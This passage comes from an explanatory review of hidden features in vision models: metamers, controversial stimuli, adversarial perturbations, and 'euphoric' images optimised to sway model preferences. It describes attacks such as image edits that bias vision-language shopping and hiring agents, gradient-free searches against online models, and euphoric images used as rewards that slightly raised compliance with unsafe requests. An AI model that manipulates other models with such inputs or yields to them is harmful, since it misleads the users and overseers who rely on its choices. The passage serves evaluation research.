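| Doubao Seed 1.6 | fewer than 10 | fewer than 10 |

The experiment does not support the researchers' conclusion that a blur too faint for people to notice biased the models' choices, most of all Claude's. The blurred rose was always in third place, and the researchers report no version in which all four roses were sharp, so a model that tends to choose the third position would produce the same results.

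Other results in the same paper make this a serious possibility. When the researchers offered four empty text options, most models preferred C, the third. When they showed identical slips of paper, several models repeatedly chose the same position. The picks in the rose experiment also depended on the language of the instructions, even though the picture was the same. GPT-5.1 favoured the blurred rose in English and the fourth rose in Chinese, and Kimi K2.5 switched from the second rose to the blurred one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that position could explain their results on two optical illusions, but do not discuss that possibility for the roses.

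The claim that people cannot see the blur is no better supported. The paper states that the blur was below the just noticeable difference for casual viewing and that someone had independently verified this. It does not report how many people looked, on what screen or how often they were right, and it does not explain what the 1% measures.

Both problems are easy to fix. The evaluator needs five pictures, one with no blur and one with the blur on each rose in turn. If $P(i \mid i)$ is the share of picks that go to rose $i$ when it is the blurred one, and $P(i \mid 0)$ is its share when none is, the effect of the blur is

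$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[P(i \mid i) - P(i \mid 0)\big].$$

The score is 0 for a model that always picks the third rose and 0.75 for one that always finds the blurred rose. Fifty picks per picture would be enough to detect a strong effect but not a weak one, because a share near 25% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Human judges can try to find the blurred rose in the same pictures, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

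### Asking a model and observing it

A hidden feature, as defined here, is one that the model responds to, so the test for one is whether a distortion changes the model's answers to other questions. Asking the model about the distortion measures only what it reports. A model can report a distortion that doesn't affect its other answers, or fail to report one that does, and the same is true of people.

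Chen and colleagues provide a rare comparison of the two measures. They compressed the pictures in MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions in 14 subtasks, to just below each model's own average JPEG threshold, and recorded how many answers changed:

| Model | JPEG quality | Answers changed, lowest to highest subtask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0% in every subtask |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0% in every subtask |
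| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 2.5–25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 0–11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 0–32.6% |

If a model's reports were a good guide to its behaviour, every row would be close to zero. The rows for GPT-4o and Gemini were, though yes-or-no answers are coarse and may not show shifts in the underlying probabilities. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely reported compression until the image was badly degraded, and by then up to a third of its answers in one subtask had changed.

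InternVL2.5-78B is the most interesting case for an evaluator who relies on human judges. Up to a quarter of its answers changed at a quality of 55, which is milder compression than the average of 48 at which people first saw flicker. At a quality of 60, answers still changed in two subtasks, artworks (2.7%) and celebrities (5.3%). The model seems to respond to something that it does not report and people do not see. But both thresholds are averages from a different set of pictures, and compression may be noticeable at a higher quality in some MME pictures. To confirm the effect, an evaluator would have to use the same pictures throughout, asking the model whether each pair differs, having judges try to tell the pair apart, and checking whether the model's answer to an ordinary question changes.

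## Building inputs on which models and people disagree

Altering an ordinary picture tests only the alterations that someone thought to try. Researchers can instead let software search for an input on which a model and people respond differently, without requiring the result to resemble any real picture or sound. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a target response, such as a high probability for "cat", and write a formula $L(x)$ that gives a smaller number the closer the model's response to the input $x$ comes to the target.
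2. Start from some input, usually random noise.
3. Compute how much a tiny increase in each pixel value would raise or lower $L$. The list of these numbers is the *gradient*, $\nabla L(x)$.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers $L$, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the response stops improving.

Each round replaces $x$ with $x - \eta \nabla L(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Training a network uses the same calculation but adjusts the network's weights instead of the picture. Adversarial perturbations usually come from such a search too, but it starts from a photograph and stays within ε of it. If the model runs on someone else's computer and the gradient is unavailable, the software can try many random variations and build on the best ones.

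### Model metamers

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that people cannot tell apart. A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the mixture looks the same as pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the eye's colour receptors. A *model metamer* is an input that a model represents almost identically to another input, though the two may look or sound unrelated to people. For example, if a model kept only the average brightness of a picture, any static with the same average brightness as a photograph of a dog would be a metamer of that photograph. Real networks keep much more information, but they discard some at each stage of processing.

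Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to find out whether networks discard the same information as people. They gave a network a photograph and recorded its activations $A$, the numbers it computes at one stage. They then started from noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to minimise

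$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert},$$

where $A'$ stands for the activations that the noise produces. Everything the network computes after that stage depends only on these activations, so when they match, the network also gives the same final answer. The match is never perfect. The researchers therefore kept a metamer only if its activations were much closer to the original's than those of random pairs of training examples, and if the network gave both the same label.

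A metamer keeps the network's output the same while the visible part $v$ of the input changes, often beyond recognition. The altered pictures in the previous section instead kept $v$ the same and changed the hidden part $h$, to see whether the output would change. A metamer shows that the network ignores differences that anyone can see, and that whatever leads it to output "dog" can be present in a picture where people find no dog.

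#### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues asked whether people could still recognise what the original showed when they saw its metamer, not whether the two looked identical. This is the fairer test, because people can tell two pictures apart by differences that have nothing to do with recognising objects. A network could therefore fail a test of identical appearance even if it recognised objects exactly as people do.

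For vision, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test, people got 89% of ordinary photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well. For hearing, participants listened to two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. In the laboratory, people had identified 86% of the words in ordinary speech.

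Metamers from the early stages of most networks closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from stage to stage. For the latest stages of all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy was close to chance, and many metamers looked like static. People's wrong answers for these images showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently suggest some other object. The two hearing networks gave similar results, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

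The researchers ruled out three explanations. Self-supervised networks produced equally unrecognisable metamers at their final stages, so training on category labels is not the cause. Networks often rely on texture more than people do, but training them to rely more on shape did not make their metamers more recognisable. Poorly matched activations were not the cause either, because the quality of the match did not predict how well people recognised a metamer.

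#### What robust training changed

Robust training made metamers from the late stages significantly more recognisable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help in the same way. Robust training usually helped the hearing networks too, especially when its perturbations altered the cochleagram (a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment) instead of the raw sound wave. Still, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than the originals in every case. Choosing from only 16 categories makes recognition look better than it is, because a vague shape with wings is enough to pick "airplane".

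More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised better, so a robustness score is a poor substitute for testing people. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (0.73), but mainly because robustly trained networks as a group differed from the rest. Among 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, resisted perturbations about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much better.

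This is because the two properties concern different sets of images. A robust network correctly labels all the pictures that look the same as a photograph of a dog, or at least more of them than an ordinary network does. It may also label as "dog" millions of pictures that do not look like dogs, and robustness tests do not include those pictures.

#### Why metamers rarely work on other models

Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers of the standard ResNet-50. If all networks had learned to ignore the same things, a metamer of one would be close to a metamer of another. Any good classifier has to ignore some things, such as which way a dog is facing. But many networks can fit the same training data, and each also ignores things that the task did not require it to. The search for a metamer can vary all of these, so the resulting image ends up unlike anything another network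 or a person would recognise.

Two further results support this account. Metamers of robustly trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised well were generally the ones that people recognised well. An evaluator can therefore screen metamers with a few other networks before paying people to look at them.

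People might also have personal metamers of this kind, in which case the result would describe recognition systems in general rather than a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues could not test this because the search requires access to a system's internal responses, which nobody has for a brain. Their main argument against it is that fairly simple changes to a network removed many of its peculiarities, so a recognition system does not need to have so many. This argument is reasonable but indirect. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to explore metamers, which may eventually allow a more direct comparison.

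### Controversial stimuli

Researchers use metamers to compare one model with people. A *controversial stimulus* is an input built so that two models, or a model and people, classify it differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed the method in *Controversial Stimuli* because accurate models agree about most ordinary test pictures, even when they use different features.

To separate two models, the researchers searched for an image that model $A$ classifies as, say, a 7 and model $B$ as a 3. They scored each candidate image by

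$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model $A$ gives to the image containing a 7. Suppose $A$ gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while $B$ gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7. The four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both models are confident and each rejects the other's answer. Starting from noise, the search adjusts the image to raise the score, and the researchers accepted images that reached 0.75.

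If one model detects only a 7 in an image and the other detects only a 3, at least one of them is wrong whatever the image shows, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. With an adversarial perturbation, someone has to confirm that the original label still holds before counting the model's response as an error.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, each built to make two models disagree. When both models had only learned to assign labels, the images were mostly meaningless to people, which counts against both models. When one was a *generative* model, which learns what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a readable digit, and people usually agreed with the generative model. A generative model also predicted people's ratings best,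 though no model fully explained them.

#### Robust models against one another

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four of the most robust classifiers of ordinary photographs. In the earlier work, people often could not recognise images built to make two robust models disagree. Such images are a weak test of whether models and people draw the line between lions and retrievers in the same place, because a classifier must label every image, even static.

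The researchers therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, can produce. BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a choice of categories into a picture. The search adjusted 130 numbers: 128 that determine the picture's appearance and 2 that set the mixture of two categories. For models $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ with target categories $A$ and $B$, it minimised

$$L(u) = -\log f_\theta(A \mid x(u)) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x(u)),$$

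where $u$ is the list of 130 numbers and $x(u)$ the resulting picture. If each model gives its target a probability of 0.9, $L$ is about 0.2. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, $L$ is about 4.6, so one model's confidence cannot make up for the other's refusal. The software used no gradients. In each round it tried 22 variations, measured $L$ for each, and shifted the next round towards the better ones. The method therefore also works on a model that an evaluator can reach only through an online service, provided that the service returns probabilities.

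The researchers used six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of categories, drawn from four kinds of animal, such as lions and golden retrievers, and four kinds of vehicle, such as race cars and container ships. They ran the search eight times for each combination, or more where needed, and kept the three most controversial pictures, for a total of 1,008 (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgments. The participants chose between the two target categories with no time limit and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

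| Who or what predicted a participant's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

Each model's figure covers only the pictures that the researchers built using that model. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the models agreed with them only 45–55% of the time, so doubt among the participants does not explain the gap.

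#### Why the four models score near 50%

Much of this result follows from how the researchers built the pictures. The two models behind each picture give opposite answers, and the participant has to choose one of the two answers, so every choice agrees with exactly one model. The two models' rates of agreement with people therefore average 50%, whatever people choose. Since each of the four models was used for half of the pictures, their four scores must also average about 50%, and the figures in the table average 50.0%.

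No set of four models could all score well on such pictures, even if each agreed with people about 99% of ordinary photographs. But the construction does not determine how the agreement is divided among the models, so one could have scored far above 50% while the others fell below it. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one model's preferences, that model scored 85–88%. With real participants, all four models scored near chance, so none was noticeably closer to people than the others. These scores do not measure how often any of the models disagrees with people in general.

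Models not used in the search give a better estimate of the general gap. The researchers tested 17 other robust classifiers on all 1,008 pictures. On average, a model agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 16). Two of these models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with a participant.

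This comparison is fairer, but selection still affects it. The search selected pictures that divide robust models, regardless of whether they divide people. The 17 models may share some weaknesses with the four that the search targeted, in which case the selection would lower their agreement with people more than people's agreement with one another. So 67.3% is probably well below the figure for ordinary photographs, and the 14-point gap may overstate the gap for pictures in general.

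Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against using a robust model to replace human observers. Robust training teaches a model to keep the same answer within a small distance of real photographs, but teaches it nothing about pictures farther away, many of which people still classify consistently. Within the group of 17 models, the more robust ones did not agree more with people, although so small a sample could reveal only a strong relationship. These results are consistent with the finding that perturbations from robust models can change what people report, because a model can share some of people's sensitivities and still place many category boundaries differently.

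Most of these disagreements involve pictures with forms that people can see, so they are not strictly cases of hidden features. They still show that an evaluator cannot predict people's answers from a model's behaviour, even when the model has passed a demanding robustness test.

### Images optimised for a model's preferences

The same kind of search can target a model's stated preferences. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measured the preferences of language models, including some that accept images, then built inputs to push those preferences to extremes.

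To measure preferences, they presented a model with two experiences, such as two conversations or two images, and asked: "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices they estimated a score $\mu$ for each experience and a spread $\sigma$ that reflects how much the score varies. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

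$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

which has the same form as the formula for a judge in a two-choice test. If both spreads are 1, a lead of one point means that the model chooses $i$ about 76% of the time.

The researchers then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of 256-by-256 images so that a model would choose them over other options. They call the results *euphorics* and images from the reverse search *dysphorics*. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walkthrough of the paper, reports that the search started from noise and ran for 500 steps. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the image's score began at about −2, passed the best natural image's score at around step 75 and levelled off near +4.5.

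The finished images look like coloured static to people. But according to the Center for AI Safety, models' descriptions of euphorics include kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. Their descriptions of dysphorics include crawling ants and a disfigured face with blood.

#### Measured effects

The walkthrough gives these figures for the euphoric images:

| Measure | For comparison | With euphoric images |
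|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own happiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Positive experiences in a standard set of conversations | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the option that leads to a euphoric image | 25% if choosing at random | 61%, 78% and 82% in three models |

In the last experiment, a model chose among four unlabelled options over 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric images, one to dysphoric images, one to more preferred natural images, and one to less preferred natural images. After trying each once, the model could choose freely. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, goes too far in comparing the results to addiction, since a model with any stable preference would keep returning to the option it scores highest.

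The euphorics also ranked above nearly all of 644 text descriptions, including ones like "cancer is cured". Euphorics did not noticeably lower the models' scores on standard knowledge, mathematics and programming tests, so the models were not simply malfunctioning. When the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance usually rose by less than 5 percentage points.

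An image built for one model had little or no effect on another, which suggests that these images depend on peculiarities of a single model, as late-stage metamers do. If the static contained kittens in some form that people overlook, other models should respond to it too, because capable vision-language models generally recognise kittens in photographs.

#### What a judge can check

When a model describes a square of static as "adorable kittens", a human judge can check very little. The judge can confirm that the image looks like static, preferably by having several people choose among possible descriptions, since people sometimes guess a network's label for a pattern that seems meaningless. The judge can also confirm that the model repeats its description when asked a neutrally worded question in a new conversation. But judges usually check a description by comparing it with the picture,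 and here the description won't match what they see, whatever the model's reason for giving it.

There are at least two possible reasons. The image may produce an embedding close to those of kitten photographs, in which case the model is treating the static as a picture of kittens. Or the search may have found pixels that make pleasant words in general more likely, and kittens are a common pleasant subject. Someone with access to the model could compare the image's embedding with those of kittens and of equally pleasant pictures, such as sunsets. Without that access, an evaluator could ask the model in separate conversations how many kittens there are and where they sit. Consistent answers would favour the first explanation and inconsistent ones the second. Random static and static built for a neutral target would serve as controls.

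#### Whether the images show wellbeing

The Center for AI Safety researchers used only forced choices in their search, but the models' ratings of their own happiness and the tone of their writing also changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying property, which they call *functional wellbeing*. They claim only that the models robustly behave as though they have wellbeing, not that the models are conscious.

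In *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026), a philosophical assessment partly funded by a fellowship at the same Center, Williams argues that the evidence does not establish this. A state with the functional role of pleasure should do more than influence what a model reports. For example, it should lead the model to seek more of whatever causes it, and it should belong to the model in a way that a character's feelings do not belong to an actor. Williams argues that the reports could equally reflect preferences, judgments about what is good, or role-play. Asking which experience made a model "more happy" presupposes that it can be happy, which might prompt the model to play a character with feelings.

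The researchers also gave models a way to end conversations, which they tended to use more in conversations with low scores. Williams considers this closer to the right kind of test, but notes that the link was much weaker in some models. Models may also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which would explain both the low scores and the early endings.

These objections also apply to the optimised images. The changes in several measures are good evidence that an image affects something that influences several outputs. But the measures are closely related, and a model that represented the static as a charming picture would choose it, rate it highly and write cheerfully afterwards, even without any state that works like pleasure. Williams also objects that the stop-button experiment had no counterpart that let a model seek more of a good experience. The repeated-choice experiment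 comes close, but a plain preference could explain its results too, because the search had selected the images for being chosen.

These images show that static can substantially change a model's ratings and the tone of its text, and that a person who reads the ratings and looks at the picture cannot tell why. Evaluators can learn this without settling the question of wellbeing.

### How the search method affects what people see

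Whether a built image is legible to people depends partly on how the software searches for it, so all this static does not by itself show that networks respond mainly to patterns that mean nothing to people. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP, the image-text encoder, without training an image generator. Like earlier searches, theirs looked for an image whose embedding matches a caption's. They changed only how the software represents the image during the search.

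An ordinary search adjusts each pixel separately. Fort and Whitaker built the image as a sum of pictures at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size:

$$x = \sum_r \text{enlarge}(p_r).$$

The search adjusts all of the pictures $p_r$ at once. One value in a coarse picture might set the brightness of a block of 100 pixels, in which case its gradient is the sum of theirs. If brightening each pixel would improve the match, the gradients add up and the whole block quickly becomes lighter. If brightening would help for half of the pixels and hurt for the other half, the gradients cancel and the block stays as it was. The search therefore builds up broad shapes much faster than fine static, and the results have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs.

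In the other searches in this section, the method also affected how recognisable the results were to people. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to their search, people recognised the metamers of a standard network better, though still much less well than ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues obtained object-like forms because their generator produces little else. When Ren and colleagues searched for text instead of images, one result was a readable list of pleasant things, including warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread.

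Fort and Whitaker's result shows that networks respond both to shapes that people recognise and to patterns that they do not, and that an unconstrained search tends to find the latter. Static is still a problem, because the same kind of network gives confident answers to it. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned about kittens should run both an unconstrained search and one that produces legible images. If the legible images raise the model's response as much as static does, the response does not require hidden patterns, although they can also produce it.

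### From one example to how often it happens

A search can find an input on which two models disagree even when an ordinary test set contains none, and one such input is enough to prove that the models differ. In an example from Golan and colleagues, two models disagreed little or not at all about 50 randomly chosen digits, but the search produced an image that one classified as a 7 and the other as a 3.

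Because a search can find very rare cases, the examples it produces are a poor guide to how common such cases are. Suppose a model responds to a hidden pattern in one input out of 100,000. A random test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing such a case, while a search may find one on every run. The search might succeed just as reliably if the true rate were one in a billion. Reznik and colleagues ran 2,688 searches of up to 500 rounds, with 22 candidates in each round, so they may have examined as many as 30 million pictures to find nearly all of the 1,008 they showed to people. A failed search is also weak evidence that no problem exists, because the software can get stuck or search in the wrong place.

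An evaluator needs a random sample of real inputs to estimate how often a problem arises in use. Constructed images can suggest what to look for in that sample, and tests such as filtering or re-encoding can then show how many of a model's answers depend on it.

A low rate of disagreement between models and people is less reassuring when someone has a reason to search for inputs that cause it, because they can produce as many as they like. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on choices between pictures in tasks such as buying products and selecting job candidates. Edits by an image-generation model significantly affected the choices, and a search that kept improving the edits biased the choices further. Sellers would have a motive to run such a search if shopping agents compared their products.

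## Deciding whether a hidden feature is real information or model error

When a model responds to something that people cannot perceive, an evaluator has to decide whether to trust the model or the judges. Suppose a model inspects photographs of 1,000 welds. It agrees with the judges about 950 of them and flags the other 50 as weak, although the judges see nothing wrong. If the judges' labels count as correct, the model scores 95%.

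The factory could then pull the 50 welds apart. If 40 of them break too easily, and both sides were right about the other 950, the model was right 99% of the time and the judges 96%. Judges who overruled the model would let 40 weak welds through. If only 5 break too easily, the judges were right 99.5% of the time and the model 95.5%, and a factory that trusted the model would scrap 45 sound welds. The original score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to decide which side to trust.

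Researchers have studied this problem mainly through adversarial perturbations, by asking whether the patterns that change one model's answer mean anything outside that model.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the definitions that most of this debate uses. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

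$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on average, but stops doing so under the worst allowed perturbation. Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If the allowed perturbations can shift it by 0.2, its worst-case average for cats is 0.3 and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 0.8, that average is −0.3, so an attacker can make the feature indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a perturbation could reverse it.

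The definition of a non-robust feature does not mention whether people can perceive it. A fine feather texture can be non-robust even though people can see it. A loud tone above the range of human hearing is hidden from people but hard to reverse with a small change.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on almost nothing else:

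1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They perturbed each training picture until the classifier assigned it to a different category, for example until it labelled a cat as a deer. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of the size they allowed would move each colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.
3. They changed the picture's label to match, so that the cat was now labelled "deer". To a person, this looks like an ordinary cat with the wrong label.
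4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on only these pictures and labels.
5. They tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they shifted the labels by a fixed rule, so that every cat became a deer, every deer a dog, and so on. They also ran both versions on a form of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

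| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the shifted version is more striking because its visible content was misleading. Every cat in the training set had the label "deer", so a classifier that learned from visible content would label ordinary cats as deer and get almost nothing right. To reach 43.7%, the new classifier must have learned something from the "deer" perturbations that is also present in ordinary photographs of deer.

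This is hard to explain if perturbations are noise. Suppose the first classifier answered "deer" whenever it saw a pattern that has no connection with deer. The second classifier would learn the same association, but this would not help it classify ordinary photographs, which do not contain the pattern.

#### Objections to the experiment

The random-label version is weaker evidence because visible features can leak into it. The random labels are unrelated to what the original pictures show, but perturbing a picture of a cat towards "deer" may also make the cat look very slightly more like a deer, in a way people would recognise if it were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a simple linear classifier on ten features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. The classifier scored 23.5% after training on the random-label pictures, which is a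 lower bound on the leakage. It scored 6.8% after training on the shifted-label pictures, worse than guessing, so leakage cannot explain the shifted-label result.

Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier had simply copied the first, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the second classifier has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. They agree that it copies features, but argue that copied features would help on new pictures only if they were useful.

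I find no good answer in the exchange to a different limitation, which matters more to an evaluator.

The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so "useful" here means only that a feature predicts the label within that collection. Compression traces are useful in this sense in the earlier example of JPEG cats and PNG dogs, and a model could pass them on to another model through relabelled pictures. The experiment rules out meaningless model errors as the whole explanation, but it does not show that the features carry information about cats themselves.

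Some of these features may be parts of things people can see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that they are typically small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. For example, a judge might see a bird's wing but miss the faint pattern along its edge that the model uses. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images.

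### Flaws in one set of weights

Adversarial perturbations often fool models other than the one they were built for, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this is hard to reconcile with the view that they exploit quirks of a single model. But an attacker can also look for perturbations that do not transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained one target classifier and ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. The search then minimised

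$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $L$ is a classifier's error for a given label. The first term pushes the target classifier $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, at 8/255:

| | Ordinary attack | Attack that spares other models |
|---|---|---|
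| Fools the target classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling: correct on ordinary pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling: gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With the second attack, the new classifier learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned from the visible content instead, so it labelled ordinary cats as deer. These perturbations are *bugs* because they work on one set of weights and carry almost no information about the categories.

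Nakkiran also built an example in which bugs arise although the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell black squares (pixel value −1) from white ones (+1), with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve it and withstand very large perturbations. But after a network had trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changing the pixel values by 0.01 was enough to flip almost all its answers. A network that stopped training early was robust. To memorise a white square labelled "black", a network has to change its answer abruptly around that picture. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in standard datasets and identified them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, though removing them was not enough to make models robust.

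Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist. They claim that fixing them would not remove the problem, because models would still use features that are useful but that a small change can reverse.

#### How common each kind is

If both kinds exist, an evaluator needs to know which kind a given perturbation is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a classifier from different starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average answer, then divided that by the typical difference in the average answer between ordinary pictures from the two categories. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed category, and a score near 0 means they barely respond. The table shows the results for an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, counting only perturbations that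 fooled it.

| Perturbation size | Classifier's accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful perturbations at 1/255 were bugs by this measure, and almost none at 8/255 were. In the bird study by Redgrave and Czajka, people rarely noticed perturbations of the smaller size and usually noticed those of the larger size. The two sets of results come from different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the perturbations people are least likely to see are also the most likely to be flaws of one model. The comparison covers only perturbations computed to fool a model, so it does not imply that faint patterns in ordinary photographs are meaningless.

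Crawford and colleagues also found that the two kinds respond to different remedies. A training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights cut the share of bugs at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. With this method, the perturbation needed to manipulate features that the copies shared stayed at about 3/255. Robust training raised it to about 13/255.

The score treats any feature that other copies of the model do not respond to as a bug, so it would misclassify a real but difficult pattern that only one training run in five happens to learn. The researchers also expect a continuum between real patterns and bugs.

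### Interference between packed features

A third account attributes the problem to how a network stores features. An embedding with 500 numbers could give each of 500 features its own direction, so that none affects the others. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than 500 by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

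This interference is usually small, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.2. Together they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the "cat" signal, which might be as much as a real cat would. The perturbation would look like noise to people because it consists of many faint, unrelated patterns.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them and made the networks more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist perturbations led them to store fewer. This is good evidence of a causal link in both directions, but only in these toy networks.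 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference between features that share dimensions.

For ResNet-18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a method for changing superposition in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break embeddings down into separate features. It reconstructed the embeddings of robust models more accurately, which suggests that those models have less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean pictures did. The paper does not report a count for random noise of equal size, which would show how much of the increase comes from the pictures being unusual.

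Gorton and Lewis propose, but do not test, a theoretical explanation that relabelling works because perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If they are right, a "deer" perturbation may combine real features of other things without containing anything specific to deer.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak in the same kind of toy network, and robust training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. The exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because the allowed perturbation was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take. The network could not have protected those features and lost little by dropping them.

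### Artefacts

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that there is a third possibility besides real patterns and noise, the *artefact*. An artefact is a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises from an interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. Someone unaware of the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself has changed, while someone who knows about it can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

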